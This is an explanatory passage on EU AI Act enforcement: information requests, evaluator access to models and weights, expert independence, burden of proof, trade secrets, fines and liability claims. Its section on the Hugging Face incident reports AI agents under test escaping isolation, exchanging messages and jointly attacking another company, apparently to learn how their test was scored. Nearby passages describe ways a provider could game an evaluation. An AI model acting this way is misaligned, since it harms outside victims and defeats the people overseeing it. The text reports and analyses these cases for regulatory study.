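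The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published the training-data summary the Act requires, or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that over 30 companies received this set. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman who gave that number for both sets together and said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

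The Commission did not name the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed recent exchanges with OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber risks but would not say whether either had received a request.

Virkkunen said more at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen may have been describing the August letters rather than new ones, since she listed the same subjects of security, external evaluation and monitoring.

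Very little about the replies is public. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Neither a request nor a long review means that the Commission has found a breach.

#### The date

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq's date can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak both reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests. Euractiv wrote that they were sent that week, which is consistent with Monday 24 August. Mätzler is in a good position to know, because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

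#### Whether the companies had to answer

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title caused confusion because Article 75a uses the same term for informal requests that a company may leave unanswered. Agence Europe reported that the member states had added this exemption during the negotiations on the 2026 amendments. Regnier added to the confusion by calling the letters "semplici richieste di informazioni" in the Italian version, which could be the legal term or could mean that they were only requests for information.

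The companies fairly clearly had to answer the August questions, whatever the title of the letter. The questions concerned the duties of model providers, so they fell under Article 91 rather than Article 75a, which covers AI systems. Article 91 has no voluntary version, since the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

Euractiv adds that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires a second request, so sending one is probably a matter of practice. The Commission would still be wise to do it, because if a letter with this title led a company to believe that it was free not to reply, a court might consider it unfair to fine the company for not answering the first time.

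### What access the Commission can demand

For an evaluation, the Act allows access to a model through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what this access can include.

| Access named in Article 2 | What it can add to the evidence |
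|---|---|
| API | Large tests of the model, much as business customers receive it |
| Internal access | The Regulation doesn't define this. It could include unreleased versions, or a version without filters, which would show whether the model or a filter refused a request |
| Source code | Rules that programmers wrote, such as which requests the software blocks before they reach the model |
| Weights | Tests on the Commission's own computers, and further training to bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show |
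| Hosting infrastructure | Which model really answers customers, and whether the security and monitoring described in the documents exist |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Whether a behaviour depends on an internal signal, such as one linked to recognising a test |

For general-purpose models, the Commission has a much stronger claim to weights than a national authority has under Article 74, which doesn't mention them. Access to the hosting infrastructure could also let an evaluator trace a customer's request to the model that answers it, which fingerprints can't do.

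The access can include everything available to the provider's own employees, who may be able to read the model's full reasoning, switch off safeguards or compare dozens of earlier versions. Without this rule, a provider could give evaluators a polished interface while its engineers used better tools to find the model's faults. The Commission can also use the rule to judge whether the access a provider offers is adequate. For example, if the provider's safety team needed a version without refusal training to measure a danger, an outside evaluator probably needs it too.

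Providers must also make sure that technical limits don't materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Speed matters because a test that supports a failure rate below 0.01% needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the provider allowed one prompt every ten seconds, that test would take three and a half days. A test that supports a rate below 0.0001% would take almost a year, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model.

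#### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what the Commission suspected. It could then train the model to refuse those prompts, and a second test would show an improvement that did not extend to ordinary use.

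Even with the logs disabled, a provider could recognise the Commission's account and send its prompts to a better-behaved model. To guard against this, evaluators would need to test through ordinary accounts as well, or check the servers.

If a provider's logs are switched off during testing and it later disputes a result, it will have no record of its own to compare with the evaluators' account. The evaluators should therefore keep every prompt, answer and setting, and record the exact model version. Logs of who has opened the weights also help a company notice a theft, so switching those off for long would be risky. The Regulation limits the power to what is "necessary", which leaves room to keep these security logs and disable only those that record the content of the tests.

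### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list compiled from such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, already support the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

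To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before it appoints them.

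These are factors to weigh, and a recent contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone. A strict ban would have removed many of the most experienced candidates, because few organisations can test a frontier model and several of them have done so by agreement with developers. Apollo Research, for example, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that depends on such agreements for early access to models may hesitate to publish a damaging result, even if the developer doesn't pay it. University researchers may have fewer ties to developers, but they may also lack experience with the newest models and the security needed to handle model weights.

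A provider can object to an expert in a reasoned statement, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. A provider therefore can't easily delay an evaluation by raising doubts about the evaluator. The Commission can also end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances seriously undermines their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

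### Negotiated access and the Commission's own test environments

Before August 2026, the Commission couldn't compel a developer to give it access to a model. It had to negotiate for access, including with Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview and with OpenAI over GPT-5.5 Cyber, both of particular interest because of their hacking abilities. When access depends on an agreement, the developer can refuse, or decide which version to provide, for how long and with which safeguards on.

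A provider that refuses access now risks a fine. Talks will still come first in many cases. The Act lets the AI Office begin a "structured dialogue" about internal tests and safeguards before it requests access. In these talks, the provider's engineers can explain how their tools work, which can save evaluators weeks. The threat of a formal decision should improve the provider's answers.

The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment, which cites the German technology site Heise. It has not said which models it would test. Running a model on its own computers would let the Commission keep its prompts private without asking the provider to switch anything off. But the Commission would need a great deal of computing power, and security good enough to protect files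 that foreign governments would like to steal. A copy of the model would also lack the filters and tools of the provider's service, so the results wouldn't necessarily show what customers can get from it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Four parties could each see a different part of what happened.

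Hugging Face saw the effects of the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. As in the Waymo school bus case, the first evidence came from outside the company responsible for the product. But a victim's records show only what reached its systems, not what instructions the agents had or whether they had tried other targets first.

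OpenAI held nearly all the other evidence, including records of the agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) could therefore draw on evidence that no outsider had. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and it had the strongest interest in how readers understood the incident.

METR, an American organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, and the research group Redwood published their own findings the same day. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. Such conclusions require access to the agents' messages and reasoning, so METR must have relied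 heavily on material from OpenAI, and it had no power to demand anything OpenAI withheld.

METR's account is more useful to a regulator than a company report alone, because a second reviewer can notice what the company left out. About 58% of the agents took part, but the model wouldn't necessarily do the same in 58% of similar tests, because the agents were communicating and one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. The episode is therefore closer to one trial than to 1,200. The conclusion about motive is also uncertain, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behaviour.

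The Commission started with less information than METR but can demand more. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The Commission also had the published reports and the voluntary documents, which it found insufficient. It can use an Article 91 request to ask for records that the outside investigators never saw, and can compare OpenAI's answers with those of other developers. It could also use an evaluation to give the same model version a similar task many times, changing one condition at a time, and find out how often the behaviour returns, which the incident alone can't show. But a new test can't replace the original records, and because the Commission has no express power to order their preservation, it needs to ask for copies early.

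#### Whether the Act applies to a model in testing

The Commission's right to this evidence is open to dispute. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

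The lawyers have the stronger argument on the text alone, because an attack by an escaped agent isn't an obvious way of placing a model on the market. But the Commission's reading better fits the purpose of the rules. If a model could cause serious harm in the EU without falling under the rules, the exclusion for testing would protect the developers with the worst security.

The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by asking about models a company already sells. The August questions on security, outside evaluators and monitoring concern how a company works, so the answers would also reveal a good deal about its unreleased models. A provider could still refuse to give the Commission access to a model it has never released, and that refusal would probably end up in court.

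#### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer could see such a model much earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The Commission's evaluators normally arrive after a release or an incident, while an embedded evaluator could watch training and internal tests as they happen, and might notice agents exchanging messages before they attacked anyone. But embedded evaluators would work under an agreement with the company, which could limit what they see, what they publish and how long they stay. Before treating their findings as independent evidence, an authority should ask to see that agreement and ask whether the evaluators could report a danger to a regulator without the company's permission.

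The same people might be the best candidates to evaluate the model for the Commission, because they would already know it and the company's tools. But their agreement with the developer would count against them under the independence rules, and they might have to judge a release they had watched and not opposed.

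## Missing, disputed and protected evidence

An authority may ask for a record that the provider never created or regards as a trade secret. Its options then depend largely on which facts each side has to prove.

### The burden of proof

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 21 puts the burden of showing conformity on the provider, so the authority doesn't first have to show that the system is faulty. This makes sense because the provider chose the tests and holds most of the records. If a lack of evidence counted in the provider's favour, it would have good reason not to collect evidence.

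The authority has more to prove when it wants to act. If it restricts a system's sale, it must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision and by what deadline. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, the authority must also rebut the presumption of conformity. It must prove the breach before it can impose a fine.

### Error rates that nobody measured

Suppose an ambulance service uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The provider launched it in January 2028 and reports that it ranks 94% of calls correctly. In May, a doctor complains that older patients with heart attacks are waiting too long. The authority asks for the error rates by patient group, and the provider replies that it never measured them.

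This reply is strong evidence of a breach, because the technical file must give accuracy figures for the specific groups the system is meant for. It doesn't prove that the software is worse for older patients, since a system that nobody tested by age might still work equally well for everyone. The authority therefore needs other evidence before it can say that patients are in danger.

The ambulance service's records could supply this evidence. Suppose that over six months, hospitals found life-threatening conditions in 180 callers over 80 and 1,000 younger ones. The software had given low priority to 27 of the older callers (15%) and 40 of the younger ones (4%). The 95% confidence interval for the older group is about 10.5% to 21%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

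The authority could then order the provider to do one or more of the following:

- test the software on each age group and complete the file by a set date
- warn every customer about the error rate for older callers
- sell the software only on condition that a person ranks calls about patients over 80
- withdraw the software from sale, or recall it by having it disabled

The authority has to order the new tests as a corrective action, because it can't get a figure that doesn't exist by demanding documents. It should also consider what would replace the software. If dispatchers make more mistakes without it, an immediate recall could harm more patients than it protects, and the authority would do better to order that humans rank the oldest callers.

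Some software of this kind is also a medical device. Medical device law has its own procedures for dangerous products, which apply instead of the AI Act's if they give equivalent protection.

#### Privacy as a reason for not measuring

The provider might say that data-protection law stopped it from testing by group. This excuse is weak for data on age but stronger for data on ethnicity or health, which EU law specially protects. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council widened the rule on using specially protected data and moved it into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, including while they are still preparing for the high-risk rules. They must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have been enough.

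The safeguards in Article 4a can also remove evidence. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not let other parties see them. An examiner in 2030 might find the results but not the data behind them. A provider could also cite the ban on outside access to refuse the authority, although Article 74 gives authorities full access to testing data. The authority could avoid both problems by having the provider repeat the calculation under supervision before deleting the data.

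Article 4a also lets the ambulance service check for bias but doesn't require it to, so the service's own failure to measure error rates by group doesn't breach that article.

### Breach, remaining risk and defective paperwork

The AI Act separates three findings that an authority can make about a high-risk system.

| Finding | What the authority has to show | What it orders first | What can follow |
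|---|---|---|---|
| The system breaches the Act (Article 79) | Sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, then a breach of any requirement or duty | Correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most | A provisional ban or restriction in that country |
| The system complies but still presents a risk (Article 82) | A risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest | Measures that remove the risk | A Commission decision on whether the order was justified |
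| The paperwork is defective (Article 83) | A listed defect, such as no CE marking, declaration of conformity, registration or technical file | Correction of the defect | Restriction, withdrawal or recall if the defect remains |

Article 79 takes its definition of a product presenting a risk from general product law, as Springlex's *Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems presenting a risk* (2024) shows. Under the 2019 Regulation, the risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose or foreseeable use. The risk shown by the ambulance figures probably meets this test. The evaluation then covers all the Act's requirements, so regulators responding to a complaint about heart attacks could also make a finding about the logs.

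If the authority knew only that the figures were missing and had no sign of danger, it might not be able to start an Article 79 evaluation. It could still order corrections under the 2019 Regulation, which allows them for non-compliance alone.

Article 79 fits the missing figures better than Article 83 does, because they concern how well the software works, and because Article 83 covers a technical file that is not available but doesn't mention one that is incomplete. The provider would probably prefer to treat the gap as defective paperwork. Article 83 is most useful for defects that an inspector can prove in minutes, because the authority doesn't have to test anything or show that anyone is at risk.

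Fifteen working days is too short for a proper study of older callers. The provider would probably have to stop selling the software, or limit its use, while it ran the tests. If it did neither, the authority could provisionally ban the software in its own country. The authority would then have to send the Commission and the other member states details of the breach and the provider's arguments. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified.

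Authorities can use part of this procedure today, but they can't use it to enforce the high-risk requirements before December 2027. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the procedure to prohibited systems, and to systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk.

### Why a clean file is not a defence

Suppose the provider did test the software on callers over 80. Before the test, it set a limit of 20% for missed emergencies. It then measured 15%, followed a harmonised standard and gave customers the figure. The software may then meet every requirement, even though it gives low priority to about one in seven of the older patients who most need an ambulance.

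Before acting under Article 82, the authority evaluates the system under Article 79 and consults the relevant fundamental-rights body. If it finds that the system complies but still presents a risk, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 82*).

The rule that compliance is not a complete defence is needed because the Act's requirements are general and the provider chooses many of the limits. Otherwise, the provider's own 20% limit would determine how many patients could be harmed. A standards committee also can't foresee every danger. American vehicle law likewise allows recalls of vehicles that meet safety standards.

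A good file still helps the provider, which could use its test data to argue that the six months of calls were unusual, or that dispatchers working alone miss even more emergencies. The authority can't rely on a missing document here, so it must prove the danger with its own evidence. It also has no breach to fine unless the provider ignores the order.

Companies can reasonably object that Article 82 makes the law less predictable, because a provider that followed every rule may still have to change its product. The main safeguard is that the Commission decides whether each national order was justified.

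### Limits on what an authority can demand

Article 78 lets authorities request only data strictly necessary for assessing the risk and using their powers. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Authorities must keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. In the ambulance case, a demand for every test that recorded callers' ages would be much easier to defend than a demand for every company email since 2024, which would probably go too far. For source code, the authority must also meet the conditions in Article 74.

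#### The right to be heard and to see the file

A national authority usually gives a company ten working days to respond before ordering a measure. If the danger is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible after issuing the order and promptly review it.

The European Commission has set out a more detailed procedure for providers of general-purpose models. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

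The provider can also ask to see the evidence against it, which may include confidential documents from competitors or from customers who complained. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, but they can't share what they read with the provider.

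This arrangement protects the other companies, but it can make a technical defence harder. An outside expert might find a damaging test in the file and be unable to ask the provider's engineers whether the test used the right version of the system. The expert has one week to request a non-confidential version for the provider, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

Similar rights apply when the AI Office investigates an AI system. In both procedures, internal documents and correspondence with national authorities cannot be accessed, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

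#### Handing over documents and admitting a breach

In the 1980s the Commission investigated a suspected cartel among plastics makers and ordered the French chemicals company Orkem to answer its questions. Orkem argued that it did not have to incriminate itself. The EU Court of Justice decided the case, *Orkem v Commission* (374/87), in 1989.

The Court held that a company must supply the facts it knows and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach. But the Commission can't force it to give answers that would amount to admitting a breach the Commission has to prove. The Court therefore allowed factual questions about the producers' meetings, but not a demand for details of any system for sharing out sales quotas, because answering would have meant conceding that the companies had one.

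*Orkem* concerned competition law, but courts would probably apply the same rule to a company investigated for breaching the AI Act. The authority in the ambulance case could ask which tests the provider ran on older callers and who approved the release, and could demand the related messages. It couldn't require the provider to admit knowingly selling a dangerous system.

The line is less clear in product law, where the provider must demonstrate conformity. "Did you measure error rates by age?" is a factual question, but answering "no" would be strong evidence of a breach. If the provider refuses to explain how its tests meet the Act, the authority can reasonably find that it has not demonstrated conformity and order a correction. It is doubtful whether the refusal could also support a fine, because under *Orkem* the authority must prove the breach.

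Individual employees have more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (C-481/19), a 2021 case about insider dealing, the Court held that a person may refuse to give answers that could establish their own liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature.

#### The dispute over trade secrets

AI companies have good reasons to worry about handing over their most valuable files. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and nobody could make the weights secret again. Details of a safety filter could help people get round it. Data sets may contain patients' records or licensed material that the provider has promised to protect. The EU has around 2,000 authorities, and companies can reasonably doubt that all of them could keep such files safe. Companies would rather let officials run tests remotely than give them copies.

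Regulators can answer that Article 78 tells authorities how to handle secrets they have received and doesn't entitle a provider to withhold them. If a company alone decided what was secret, it could hide evidence of its own breach. Volkswagen's cheating software and Arconic's failed fire test were both confidential business information. Disclosing the ambulance software's error rates by age would do little to help a competitor copy it.

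EU judges have been sceptical of broad secrecy claims. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (C-175/18 P), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. In 2020 the Court of Justice refused to presume that such reports are confidential, so a company has to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that a company that withholds an explanation to protect trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

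The Commission's procedure for model providers also discourages blanket claims of confidentiality. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document and supply a version with the confidential information removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

Companies have a strong case for withholding weights and source code, but a much weaker one for withholding test results, complaints and incident records. Authorities need these records far more often than weights or source code, so they can usually avoid the hardest disputes.

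### Fines for false answers

The provider in the ambulance case truthfully admitted that it had no figures, so it did not risk a fine for giving a false answer. Inventing figures would have been a separate breach. The table gives the maximum fines for answers to different kinds of request, and Mondaq also summarises these fines.

| Request | Answers that can lead to a fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
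| From a national authority or notified body | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
| From the AI Office about an AI system, informal | Incorrect or misleading | €7.5 million or 1% |
| From the AI Office about an AI system, by formal decision | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | €7.5 million or 1% |
| From the Commission about a general-purpose model | No answer, or one that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading | €15 million or 3% |

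The higher of the two amounts normally applies, but in the first three rows the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €50,000 for a false answer about its system.

For AI systems, these maximums are oddly low. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for breaching the high-risk requirements, but only €10 million for lying about the breach. The higher maximum also applies to ignoring a formal decision from the AI Office, so a provider could be fined more for refusing to answer than for answering falsely.

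A false answer can still leave a company worse off, because the company may be fined for lying as well as for the breach. The AI Office can also reopen a case it closed by accepting the company's commitments, if it relied on incomplete or misleading information from the company. Cruise lost its permits after submitting an incomplete report, and that loss mattered far more to it than the fines.

### Evidence in compensation claims

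People injured by a product can also obtain evidence through the courts. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

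Suppose an 84-year-old woman dies of a heart attack after the ambulance software gave her call low priority, and her family sues the provider. The family must first present enough facts and evidence, such as the call record and a cardiologist's opinion, to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

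According to the Directive's recitals, this evidence can include new documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A provider with logs of past calls might therefore have to calculate error rates by age, even if its file contained no such figures.

If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

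If the provider had no figures or logs, it might argue that it had withheld nothing. The family could then rely on the provider's failure to meet the AI Act's testing requirements. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. This could matter for software whose engineers can't explain a particular ranking. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the software works equally well for older callers.

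A regulator can order changes that protect every caller, while the court decides only whether this family receives compensation. But the court can respond more strongly when evidence is withheld. The AI Act has no general rule letting an authority presume a system is dangerous because its provider withheld a record. The authority can find that the provider has not demonstrated conformity, but it needs other evidence to show a risk.

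A regulator's recall or other safety measure can help the family, because the court must take it into account when deciding whether the product was defective. The family may find it harder to get the regulator's evidence, because Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information and the AI Office may use what it collects about an AI system only for the purposes of the Act.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination. The rejected applicant in the earlier examples therefore can't use it to obtain the CV tool's records. The Commission proposed separate rules that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in other damages claims, but withdrew them in 2025.
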